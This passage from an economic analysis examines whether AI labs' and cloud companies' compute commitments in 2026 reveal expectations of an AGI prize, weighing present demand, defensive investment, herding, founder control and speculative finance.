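OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030, and the figure in a July presentation was $856 billion, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The $1.4 trillion that Sam Altman defended in November 2025 covered about eight years, so the February figure wasn't necessarily a cut.

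These are plans rather than contracts, and OpenAI expects customers to pay for most of them. It forecasts $840 billion in revenue and $262 billion in non-computing costs from 2026 through 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). Investors and lenders would have to cover the $278 billion that revenue does not. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March but is on track to use it up by 2028.

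OpenAI's announcements are weaker evidence than its budget. According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced partnerships in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts of computing, many of them on unclear terms. At Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, 30 gigawatts would cost $300–450 billion a year, while OpenAI's plan averages about $170 billion a year. Much of that capacity must therefore arrive late in the decade, cost less than he thinks or never be built.

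Anthropic's spending is easier to examine because its prospectus lists contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the first public version. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that MarketWatch's similar estimate of $807 billion mixes fixed commitments with spending that may never happen. Anthropic then gave its own totals of $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the later total is due within a year of September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

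The total was nearly seven times the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. Hindustan Times reports that the stock market listing raised about $79.4 billion more. Including that money would lower the ratio to a little over four.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161 | five-year leases | Only if there is a default |
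| Google | at least 121.3 | to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | through 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from March 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110 | to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

Most of these terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), and the Broadcom terms come from Parekh and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). Anthropic owes the minimums even if it doesn't use the computers. If it uses only $80 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it still owes the other $30 billion, as Mint's *Explained* describes.

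About $680 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in AI commitments is firm. The other $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The total leaves out another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed value, mostly for Google's chips.

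Even a firm commitment overstates what Anthropic itself could lose, because its suppliers and lenders would bear part of the loss if it went bankrupt. In one $63 billion deal, Broadcom has guaranteed part of Anthropic's lease obligations and could lose up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

### Whether there is a shortfall

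We must also discount Anthropic's commitments before comparing them with the ceiling. At a 15 percent discount rate, $900.9 billion is worth about $440 billion today if Anthropic spreads the later payments evenly through 2045, and about $500 billion if they end by 2036. Both figures exceed the $300 billion ceiling. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. Two thirds of the discounted commitments is roughly $290–330 billion, close to the ceiling. Some of that research only keeps current customers from leaving, so the amount spent on winning AGI must be smaller.

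But Amodei's stated confidence in the prize is far above 30 percent. If Anthropic gave it a 90 percent chance and expected it in four years, the ceiling would be about $1 trillion, roughly twice its commitments. With a prize of $30 trillion, the ceiling would be $3 trillion. Whether Anthropic is spending too little for its stated beliefs therefore depends mostly on which of Amodei's statements we use.

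### Amodei's explanation

Patel asked Amodei why he wasn't buying as much computing as possible if a country of geniuses was one to three years away and worth trillions.

Amodei answered that he is much surer about the technology than about when it will earn money. He thought the chances were about even that the geniuses would arrive within one to three years, but the trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five. Anthropic has to order data centers a year or two ahead. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027. Ordering enough data centers for that level of revenue would cost $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue reached only $800 billion after such an order, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

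At a conference in December 2025, he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, according to EconoTimes. Its orders therefore understate the revenue it expects.

The risk of bankruptcy can limit spending even by a lab that is certain AGI is coming. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, and a huge order would raise its value by half if revenue arrives on time but destroy the company if revenue comes a year late. The lab should place the order only if it thinks revenue is more than two thirds likely to arrive on time. At 60 percent it should refuse, even if it has no doubt that the revenue will come eventually. If the lab's value and the gain from the order were both ten times as large, the threshold would still be two thirds. A lab's caution about an order that could bankrupt it is therefore weak evidence of how large a prize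 it expects.

Amodei gave two other reasons. He said nobody could deliver $10 trillion of computing in 2027 because that much doesn't exist. He also doubted that $1 trillion a year would help much more than $300 billion, since each additional dollar of research computing improves a model less than the last dollar did. Patel objected that it would help if a competitor were buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that it would help somewhat, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. In the contest formula's terms, he seems to think r is low at this level of spending, which would keep a lab well below its ceiling even with unlimited cash and chips.

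Patel remained skeptical, saying that someone who thought the industry was ten years from earning trillions would be just as cautious as Amodei. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to imagine the industry not earning trillions before 2030.

### Disbelief or constraints

Events since that interview support part of Amodei's explanation. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic needed its $5 billion of expensive short-term computing because customers wanted more than it had, and it usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Anthropic had underestimated ordinary demand, as companies that plan for low growth often do.

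Anthropic also appears to have been unable to buy all the computing capacity it wanted. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026) reports that the company told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) reports that the prospectus also mentions delays in connecting data centers to the power grid and possible chip shortages. The $5 billion Anthropic paid for short-term computing makes the claim credible, even though a company selling shares has some reason to blame its limits on suppliers rather than weak demand.

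A chip shortage can't fully explain why labs don't spend more, because chips go to whoever pays most. A lab that was sure of earning trillions should outbid companies that want the same chips to sell advertising. If it doesn't, it must lack the money, fear bankruptcy, expect little benefit from more computing or doubt its own forecast. Borrowing is certainly expensive for Anthropic. It can pay some of its lease bills by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, but the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions.

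We can separate these explanations by watching what labs do when a constraint loosens. If financing was holding them back, they should order more computing soon after raising money. OpenAI's computing plan grew by $256 billion between February and July, and it raised $122 billion during that period. But yearly figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) imply that it had expected to burn $179 billion in total from 2026 through 2030. That forecast rose to $278 billion, an increase of only about $100 billion. OpenAI therefore seems to expect customers to pay for most of the plan's growth, so better sales forecasts could explain the growth as well as easier financing could.

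OpenAI has also been spending sooner than planned. It is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Early in the year, the forecasts were $25 billion and $57 billion. The two-year total has barely changed, so the jump in 2026 is poor evidence that OpenAI now expects a larger prize.

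Anthropic's listing offers a cleaner test of whether financing limits its spending on computing. But on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of models for as long as safety requires. If Anthropic now orders little more computing, it could be keeping that promise rather than doubting the payoff.

Chips may soon provide another test. In early December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If a chip shortage was holding the labs back, they should order more as chips become cheaper and easier to get. If they don't, either something else limits them or they don't expect extra computing to be worth its price. Because labs book so far ahead, their response will appear in new contracts long before it appears in their spending.

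Anthropic can first give notice on its SpaceX contract in March 2027. If it canceled without replacing the capacity, despite having $79.4 billion of new money, the decision would be much harder to explain by a shortage of chips or cash. Canceling to rent the same capacity for less elsewhere would be ordinary bargaining.

A lab that believed in AGI but feared bankruptcy would also pay extra for flexibility, such as an option on computing capacity that it could drop if revenue came late. An option on enormous capacity would be of little use to a lab that expected only steady growth. Anthropic's right to cancel the SpaceX deal is somewhat like such an option, but outsiders don't know how much extra Anthropic pays for it.

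## Spending to serve present customers or protect an existing business

A company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers without expecting AGI, either because customers are already waiting for the computing capacity or because it fears that rivals' AI will take over its existing business. The companies' results for the third quarter of 2026 contain evidence of both motives.

### Growth, backlogs and shortages

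| | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) | Growth in a year | Backlog ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 46.0 | 39 percent | 578 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48 percent | 677 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103 percent | 561 |

A backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Microsoft's backlog covers all its contracts with businesses, including Office subscriptions. The AWS backlog figure comes from Wallstreetcn's *现金流“烧穿了”！* (2026) and the other AWS figures from Amazon (2026). Azure's figures come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* and Martin's *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (2026). Google Cloud's come from Cai and Sriram's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

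Alphabet expects to turn more than 55 percent of Google Cloud's backlog into revenue within two years. That would average at least $154 billion a year, compared with about $123 billion a year now, so Google Cloud would have to grow just to fulfill its existing contracts on that schedule.

Customers also seem to use new capacity as soon as it is available. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet is renting capacity from other companies even though this lowers its profit margins. On Bedrock, an Amazon service that runs models from many developers, customers processed nearly 17 times as many tokens (small units of text) as a year earlier. Because token counts measure actual use, they are better evidence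 of demand than a backlog, which records what customers have promised to buy.

Google Cloud's growth overstates the demand for its data centers, however, because some of it came from selling Google's own chip systems to other companies. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales were a meaningful contributor to the growth.

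Frontier labs also account for much of the backlogs. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45 percent of its backlog, and Anthropic's minimum commitments to Amazon and Google each equal about a fifth of that company's backlog. If labs pay these bills with investors' money, the backlogs partly reflect investors' hopes for AGI.

Anthropic relies much less on investors to pay for computing than it did. Its computing and infrastructure costs fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Customers who were already paying for Claude a year ago now spend about nine times as much. OpenAI still expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, so its contracts are weaker evidence of what ordinary customers want.

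Even a company with no interest in AGI has to build for demand it can only forecast. Amazon's AI cloud business was earning a little over $25 billion a year in July, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026), about a ninth of the $220 billion the company plans to spend in 2026. By Wachter and Wachter's method, roughly $80 billion of that budget replaces worn-out equipment, and the other $140 billion has to earn about $55 billion a year after operating costs. AWS's annual revenue rose by about $52 billion over the past year. Repeating that growth would not be enough, because operating costs still have to be subtracted from it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecasts growth of more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. From the present level, 40 percent growth would add about $74 billion in annual revenue in the first year and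 $103 billion in the second, which could justify the budget without any AGI prize.

### How labs divide their computing

Anthropic's accounts provide the best published figures on how a lab divides its computing between customers and research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 27 percent of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44 percent a year earlier, and at most another 7 percent to free access. The rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

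OpenAI appears to have divided its computing spending similarly in 2024. Of about $7 billion in total, only about $2 billion went to serving users, according to a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

Present demand can't explain how Anthropic splits its computing between research and serving customers. The company told investors that customers want more computing than it has, and each dollar it spent on serving them brought in almost $7 of revenue. A lab that cared only about this year's profit would have moved computing from research to customers. Anthropic must expect its research to be worth more than the sales it is giving up.

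Some of the research only keeps present customers from leaving, and Anthropic's employees also use Claude for ordinary work. Two thirds is therefore an upper limit on the share of Anthropic's computing that goes toward winning the race to AGI, though uncertainty about free access could shift that limit somewhat. The true share could be far lower.

The split helps estimate f, the fraction of spending that counts as race spending in the contest formula. A hyperscaler that rents a data center to Anthropic collects the same rent whether Anthropic uses it for customers or research. If labs rent 40 percent of the capacity that the five companies build with their $2.45 trillion, and use two thirds of that capacity for research, f is about 27 percent and the implied prize spread falls from $3.1 trillion to about $0.8 trillion. The 40 percent is an illustration, and the hyperscalers' own research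 would raise f.

### Why an incumbent might spend more than a newcomer

Defensive investment is spending meant to avoid losing an existing business. Economists disagree about whether an established company has more reason to innovate than a newcomer, and the answer depends on what happens if the established company does nothing.

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer with no existing product, because part of what the monopolist earns from a new product only replaces what it already earned from the old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

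Gilbert and Newbery (1982), in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, considered a monopolist that expects a newcomer to get an innovation if the monopolist doesn't. Without the innovation, the monopolist would lose part of its current market. It will outbid the newcomer if its profit as a monopolist exceeds the combined profit the two companies would make by competing. It usually does, because competition lowers prices and so passes some of the profit to customers.

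Suppose a firm earns $100 billion a year and expects to earn $70 billion if it falls behind in AI and $110 billion if it leads. A newcomer that got ahead would earn $20 billion.

| | If the firm leads in AI | If it doesn't | What leading is worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will develop the AI (Arrow) | $110 billion | $100 billion | $10 billion a year |
| The newcomer will develop it (Gilbert and Newbery) | $110 billion | $70 billion | $40 billion a year |

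The newcomer would pay up to $20 billion a year to lead. The firm would pay $10 billion if it felt safe and $40 billion if it felt threatened. Of that $40 billion, $30 billion is the loss it avoids. Discounted at 15 percent, a permanent loss of $30 billion a year is worth $200 billion today, about as much as Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. But spending rarely guarantees that a firm will avoid the loss. If it lowered the chance of falling behind from 50 to 20 percent, the reduced risk would justify spending only $60 billion.

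Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but didn't offer one widely until 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. Arrow's effect could explain the wait, although Google also worried that a chatbot would give false answers. The threat of entry could explain why Google then rushed.

Gilbert and Newbery's result is weaker when innovation is uncertain. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) showed that a monopolist may invest less than its challenger if luck determines when either succeeds and the innovation would take over most of the market. The monopolist keeps collecting its old profits until someone succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Gilbert and Newbery also assumed that the winner could keep others out with a patent. An AI company that outspends one rival may soon have to outspend the next, which makes protection more expensive and less reliable.

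### Cloud companies matching one another

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, applies a similar argument to the cloud. It asks readers to imagine owning the world's only AI company and knowing that AI will matter as much as the internet. The owner would build slowly, wait for revenue, and change the design of later data centers after seeing how cooling systems performed. Sequoia concludes that faith in AI can't by itself explain why companies are building so fast.

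Sequoia attributes the spending to rivalry among Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The three were defending a cloud market worth about $250 billion at the time, and whenever one of them escalated, the others had a reason to follow. Shortages made waiting riskier, because a rival could buy the land and power first. Sequoia adds that overbuilding may be a rational defense, since only companies that can survive large write-offs can afford to compete. Sequoia has an interest in the subject because it invests in startups, which it expects to benefit from cheap computing.

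If rivalry makes companies build sooner, some of their spending through 2027 is for demand they expect only later. Wachter and Wachter would then overestimate the productivity gain that companies think has already happened.

Budgets that rise together are weak evidence for Sequoia's account, because growing demand would have the same effect. Market shares are more informative. AWS is the largest of the three clouds but the slowest-growing, and its share of their combined revenue fell from about 47 percent to 42 percent in a year. Jassy told investors that Amazon has to invest to stay in the lead. He also expects six to eight comparable frontier models in two or three years, with most businesses using several. So Amazon can have a strong reason to keep up with other clouds even if it doubts that any one lab will take the whole market.

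### Alphabet's slowing search business

AI could replace Alphabet's search engine, so the company has more than its cloud business to defend. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third. If it had stayed at 19 percent, third-quarter search revenue would have been about $4 billion higher.

But people don't seem to be leaving Google. Search queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Clicks on ads rose only 8 percent and the price per click rose 4 percent, according to Alphabet's filing, as reported in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Together, these increases account for the 12 percent growth in revenue. Cai and Sriram report that Schindler blamed the slowdown on greater use of AI Mode, where Google is still experimenting with ads.

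This looks more like Arrow's replacement effect than a loss to rivals, since Google's new product is taking revenue from its old one. Alphabet may have accepted the lost revenue because it thought users would otherwise go to ChatGPT. Nobody can observe how many would have left, so we can't tell from the results whether keeping them was worth it. The loss could also be temporary, as Hargreaves Lansdown's *Alphabet (Q3 Results)* (2026) describes early signs that ads perform well in Google's AI products.

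We can check whether protecting its existing business and serving cloud customers could together justify Alphabet's spending. Wachter and Wachter calculate that Alphabet will add $260 billion of capital by the end of 2027, which has to earn $104 billion a year. Alphabet's operating profit outside the cloud is running at about $118 billion a year, so if AI spending prevents a loss of 30 percent of that, it saves $35 billion a year. Google Cloud's operating profit more than tripled to $11.1 billion in the third quarter, as International Business Times UK reported, which is a rate of $44 billion a year. The two add up to $79 billion a year, compared with the $104 billion needed.

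The two add up to about $79 billion, which is less than the $104 billion. The real gap is smaller, because the cloud profit already has depreciation subtracted, while the $104 billion includes money to cover it. Some of the cloud profit comes from older equipment, and the 30 percent is an assumption. Still, Alphabet doesn't need to expect AGI for spending on this scale to make sense.

### Defense as part of the prize

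In race models, avoiding a loss is part of the prize, because the spread counts avoided losses as well as gains. The threatened firm in the example has a spread of $40 billion a year, most of it from avoided losses. A good enough chatbot could create that threat, so companies can end up in an expensive race even if none of them expects AGI.

An estimate of the prize spread should include defensive spending, but a test of whether executives believe in AGI should exclude it. Both should exclude spending that customers will pay for no matter who leads.

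Defending an existing business may increase spending more than it increases risk-taking. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety depends on enmity, which is the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, divided by what the winner would lose in a disaster. Two newcomers that would each earn $40 billion a year if they won and nothing if they lost have full enmity and, as in the earlier example, choose a safety level of 0.5. Two established firms that would each earn $110 billion if they won and $70 billion if they lost have the same gap, but their enmity is only 0.36 because a disaster would destroy much more, so they choose complete safety. This assumes that the firms recognize the danger and that falling behind would leave most of their business intact.

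A company can also reduce its prize spread by owning part of a rival. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing, resell Claude and compete with it. If Anthropic wins, they share in its profits and keep a large customer, which reduces their loss and should make them less desperate to win with their own models.

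### Telling the explanations apart

| Reason for spending | Who should spend most | On what | If customer demand slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present demand | Companies that sell computing | Capacity for paying customers | Orders fall, starting with chips |
| Defense | Companies with a business that AI threatens | Products that keep users from leaving, even if they earn little | Spending continues while rivals remain a threat |
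| AGI prize | Companies that think they could win | Research, even while customers wait | Research continues while money lasts |

Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by present demand, because Meta has no public cloud business. It even buys computing from others, including under a new agreement with AWS. Meta could still be spending to meet ordinary needs, since it uses AI to rank posts and target ads. It could also be protecting its social networks from AI products that compete for people's time. The lack of cloud customers therefore doesn't show that Meta's spending is purely a bet on superintelligence.

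How companies divide scarce chips may be more revealing than which company spends most. Anthropic keeps most of its computing for research while customers wait, which fits pursuing the AGI prize better than serving present demand. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that in July Microsoft was giving chips to its Copilot assistant before Azure customers. Microsoft may have been protecting Office, where many people use Copilot, or Copilot may have earned more per chip.

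No large cloud company has yet faced a clear fall in demand. The closest sign of one is at Microsoft, where new commercial bookings fell 12 percent from a year earlier and the backlog stayed flat from June to September, according to Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026). But a single large contract with a lab can distort one quarter's bookings, and Microsoft expects Azure to grow even faster this quarter.

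If demand weakened, chip purchases should fall before construction does. The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026) reports that about three quarters of Microsoft's capital expenditure last quarter went to short-lived equipment such as memory chips and storage. A company serving only present customers could stop replacing such equipment within a few years. Long contracts would delay other spending cuts. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments, almost twice Google Cloud's backlog, and some run past 2031, so it might keep spending for years after demand had slowed.

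A fall in the labs' research spending would be harder to interpret. Customers now fund much of that research, so a lab that still expected an enormous prize might have to cut back if its sales disappointed.

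## Herding, managers' interests and speculative finance

Inferring a prize from spending assumes that each company formed its own estimate of the prize and that its managers spent what that estimate justified. Companies may instead take their estimates from one another, and managers may spend to protect their careers or pursue their own ambitions. Overoptimistic investors can also provide capital so cheaply that companies build more than they otherwise would.

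### Copying rivals

Herding means copying other investors, either because they seem to know something or because a mistake is less risky when others make it too. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch 1992) showed that copying can be rational for each person and still lead the whole group to the wrong choice.

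Suppose five companies decide in turn whether to build a large data center, which is equally likely to pay off or fail. Each has private research that is right 70 percent of the time. Each sees earlier companies' decisions but not their research, and follows its own research if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two companies build, both must have had favorable research. Even if the third company's research is unfavorable, the two favorable results outweigh it, so the company puts the chance of success at 70 percent and builds. The third would have built whatever its research found, so the fourth and fifth learn nothing from its decision and also build, whatever their own research found. This is an information cascade, and it can happen even if three of the five companies have unfavorable research.

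The five decisions reflect only two judgments, which support an 84 percent chance of success. An observer who took the decisions for five independent judgments would put the chance at almost 99 percent. If the data center is going to fail, a long line of companies still has about a 16 percent chance of ending up in a cascade of building. If 25 companies pooled their research instead, the majority would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

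In a cascade, a company's spending is still a fair guide to how hard it will race, but it is poor evidence of how large the prize is.

I doubt that a pure cascade explains the hyperscalers' budgets. In the example, each company either builds or doesn't, but real companies choose how much to spend, and one that raises its budget less than its rivals reveals some of its doubts. Cascades also break easily. In the example, a single unfavorable public report, only as accurate as one company's research, would make the next company with unfavorable research decide not to build. Many investors saw DeepSeek's R1 as that kind of news in January 2025, yet the hyperscalers have more than doubled their spending since. A simpler explanation is that they could see their own customers waiting for capacity.

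Managers may also copy rivals against their own judgment. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) assumes that nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which managers are able. Able managers tend to agree because their judgments reflect the same facts, while the others are guessing. A manager who fails along with rivals therefore looks less incompetent than one who fails alone, since the shared failure may be bad luck.

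As an example with invented numbers, suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all see the same evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time, and each of the others guesses at random. A board watches two managers decide whether to build, assumes that each followed his own judgment, and later learns who was right.

| The manager was | Board's estimate of the chance that he is able |
|---|---|
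| Right, and so was the other | 64 percent |
| Wrong, and so was the other | 53 percent |
| Right, but the other was wrong | 47 percent |
| Wrong, but the other was right | 20 percent |

A manager's reputation fares better here if he is wrong along with others than if he is right alone. If he cares enough about his reputation, he will match a rival's data centers even when he expects them to lose money, so his spending will overstate the prize he expects.

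Shareholder pressure on executives to match their rivals' spending seems to have reversed by late 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that only 16 percent of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America in November wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. Oracle's shares rose almost 11 percent on the day it said it would limit outside financing, according to Mediafax. Executives who spent less than their rivals would probably have pleased investors, but they might still fear being blamed years later for missing AGI.

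Budgets that rise together can't show herding, because all the companies see the same news. *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2021) addresses this problem for American companies in general. Suppose company A competes with B, and B competes with C, but A and C share no market. Something that changes C's investment should affect A's only through B. The study found that companies invest more when their competitors do, especially smaller companies with less precise information, as one would expect if companies were learning from one another.

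The hyperscalers compete too directly for that method to work well. Researchers would need the date and size of every budget revision, each company's customer orders, and events unrelated to AI demand that changed one company's spending. Microsoft's late deliveries may be one such event. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that the company spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had projected. If rivals that knew only the lower figure had trimmed their plans, that would suggest copying. But five companies are a tiny sample, and rivals may buy more when Microsoft buys less because more chips are available. A company could also match its rivals' spending to defend its market, not because it learned anything from them.

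### Idle cash

Jensen (1986) argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that when a company earns more cash than it can invest profitably, managers put the excess into poor projects when they should return it to shareholders, because running a larger company brings them more power and often more pay. A reason to spend that managers have but shareholders don't share is an agency motive. Jensen's main example was the oil industry, which kept exploring heavily after the price rises of the 1970s although the average return was below the cost of capital.

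This theory seemed a possible fit for the hyperscalers while their profits covered everything they built. According to PYMNTS, however, the five spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in.

| | Free cash flow, latest quarter ($ billion) | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +18.6 | Negligible |
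| Meta | −2.1 | 60.6 percent |
| Oracle | −5.4 | About 40 percent |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | About half, between two founders |
| Amazon | −34.9 | About a tenth |

The Amazon and Oracle figures are operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, as given by Moltzen (2026) in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge*. The late deliveries raised Microsoft's figure, but it would have been well above zero without them.

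Jensen used "free cash flow" to mean the cash left over once a company has paid for all its good projects. Companies report it after subtracting all capital expenditure, so a negative figure doesn't by itself refute him. A manager who wasted every spare dollar on data centers would report zero free cash flow. The stronger evidence against the idle-cash explanation is that outsiders had to agree to provide the rest of the money. Alphabet and Meta have both sold shares as well as debt, and LaC News24 reports that the five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

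More outside money will probably follow. JPMorgan expects companies to raise $450 billion of investment-grade debt for AI in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026). Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the five companies also have about $2.8 trillion of commitments that the rating agency Moody's mostly leaves out of their debt, including about $1 trillion of data center leases that haven't started.

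But cash from operations still covered about 86 percent of the five companies' spending in the latest quarter. Bank of America forecasts a shortfall of $163 billion on spending of up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, which implies the same share. Lenders and new shareholders can therefore refuse to fund only about a seventh of the spending, and managers still decide alone how to use the rest of the money.

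Alphabet hadn't run out of cash either. It raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, more than four times its shortfall, and finished with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to International Business Times UK. That reserve could cover the same shortfall every quarter for seven years. Alphabet may have been preparing for much higher spending in 2027, but it didn't need to persuade investors to fund what it built that quarter.

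### Founder control

Outside finance is weaker evidence against the view that founders spend for reasons of their own. New investors can refuse to buy shares, but after buying they may have little influence over what the company does.

Meta is the clearest case of founder control. Some of its shares carry ten votes each, so Mark Zuckerberg has 60.6 percent of the votes with 13.4 percent of the shares. On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares. CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* reports that a committee of directors proposed ending his extra votes in certain cases, such as if he left the company. He indicated that he would not support that, or any large share sale that reduced his control.

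Meta told investors that it would need to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" over several years (Méndez, *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns*, 2026). Within a week it had announced a plan to raise $97.5 billion: $25 billion of common stock, $12.5 billion of preferred stock and up to $60 billion in gradual sales once the nonvoting shares are trading (Business Standard, *Meta eyes record $97.5 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push*, 2026). Zuckerberg didn't urgently need the new nonvoting shares to protect his voting majority. The committee's bank estimated that Meta could sell about $700 billion of ordinary shares before he fell below half of the votes (Clubic, *13,4 % du capital, 60,6 % des voix*).

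Owning only 13.4 percent of Meta doesn't by itself give Zuckerberg a reason to overspend, because he bears 13.4 percent of the cost and receives 13.4 percent of the profit. The distortion comes from benefits that he doesn't share, such as prestige or influence over a powerful technology. If winning is worth B to him personally, his share of the company is s and the company's prize is W, he behaves as if the prize were

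W + B ÷ s.

A personal benefit of $10 billion to Zuckerberg would therefore make Meta compete as if the prize were about $75 billion larger. He can sell his nonvoting shares over eight years without losing votes, as long as he stays in charge. If he sold them all, his stake would fall to about 6.7 percent, and the same benefit would raise the $75 billion to about $149 billion.

Outsiders don't know whether B is large. Most of Zuckerberg's fortune is in Meta, so a failed bet would cost him tens of billions of dollars, which might make him more cautious than a diversified shareholder. Founder control also doesn't explain the differences among the companies. Amazon had by far the largest shortfall, although Jeff Bezos has only about a tenth of its votes and no longer runs it.

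### Optimism that pays for itself

In Jensen's account and in reputational herding, managers know that they are overspending. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which investors sincerely expect too much. Their optimism raises the value of AI companies, which leads the companies to build more, and what they build can outlast the optimism.

Investment in the model depends on q, the market value of capital divided by the cost of replacing it. Capital grows each year at the rate

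ψ × log q − δ,

where δ is depreciation and ψ is how strongly companies respond to valuations. In Caballero's illustration, ψ is 0.4 and δ is 5 percent. Companies then replace exactly what wears out when q is 1.13. If q is a tenth higher, their capital grows by about 3.8 percent a year.

In Caballero's model, the economy can settle at a low or a high level of capital. At the high level, AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital. Richer owners save more and accept a lower return, which sustains the larger capital stock. With illustrative numbers, the high level has about 31 percent more capital than the low one, and the interest rate is about 2.6 percent instead of 3.0 percent. Caballero didn't fit these numbers to data, so they show only how the mechanism works.

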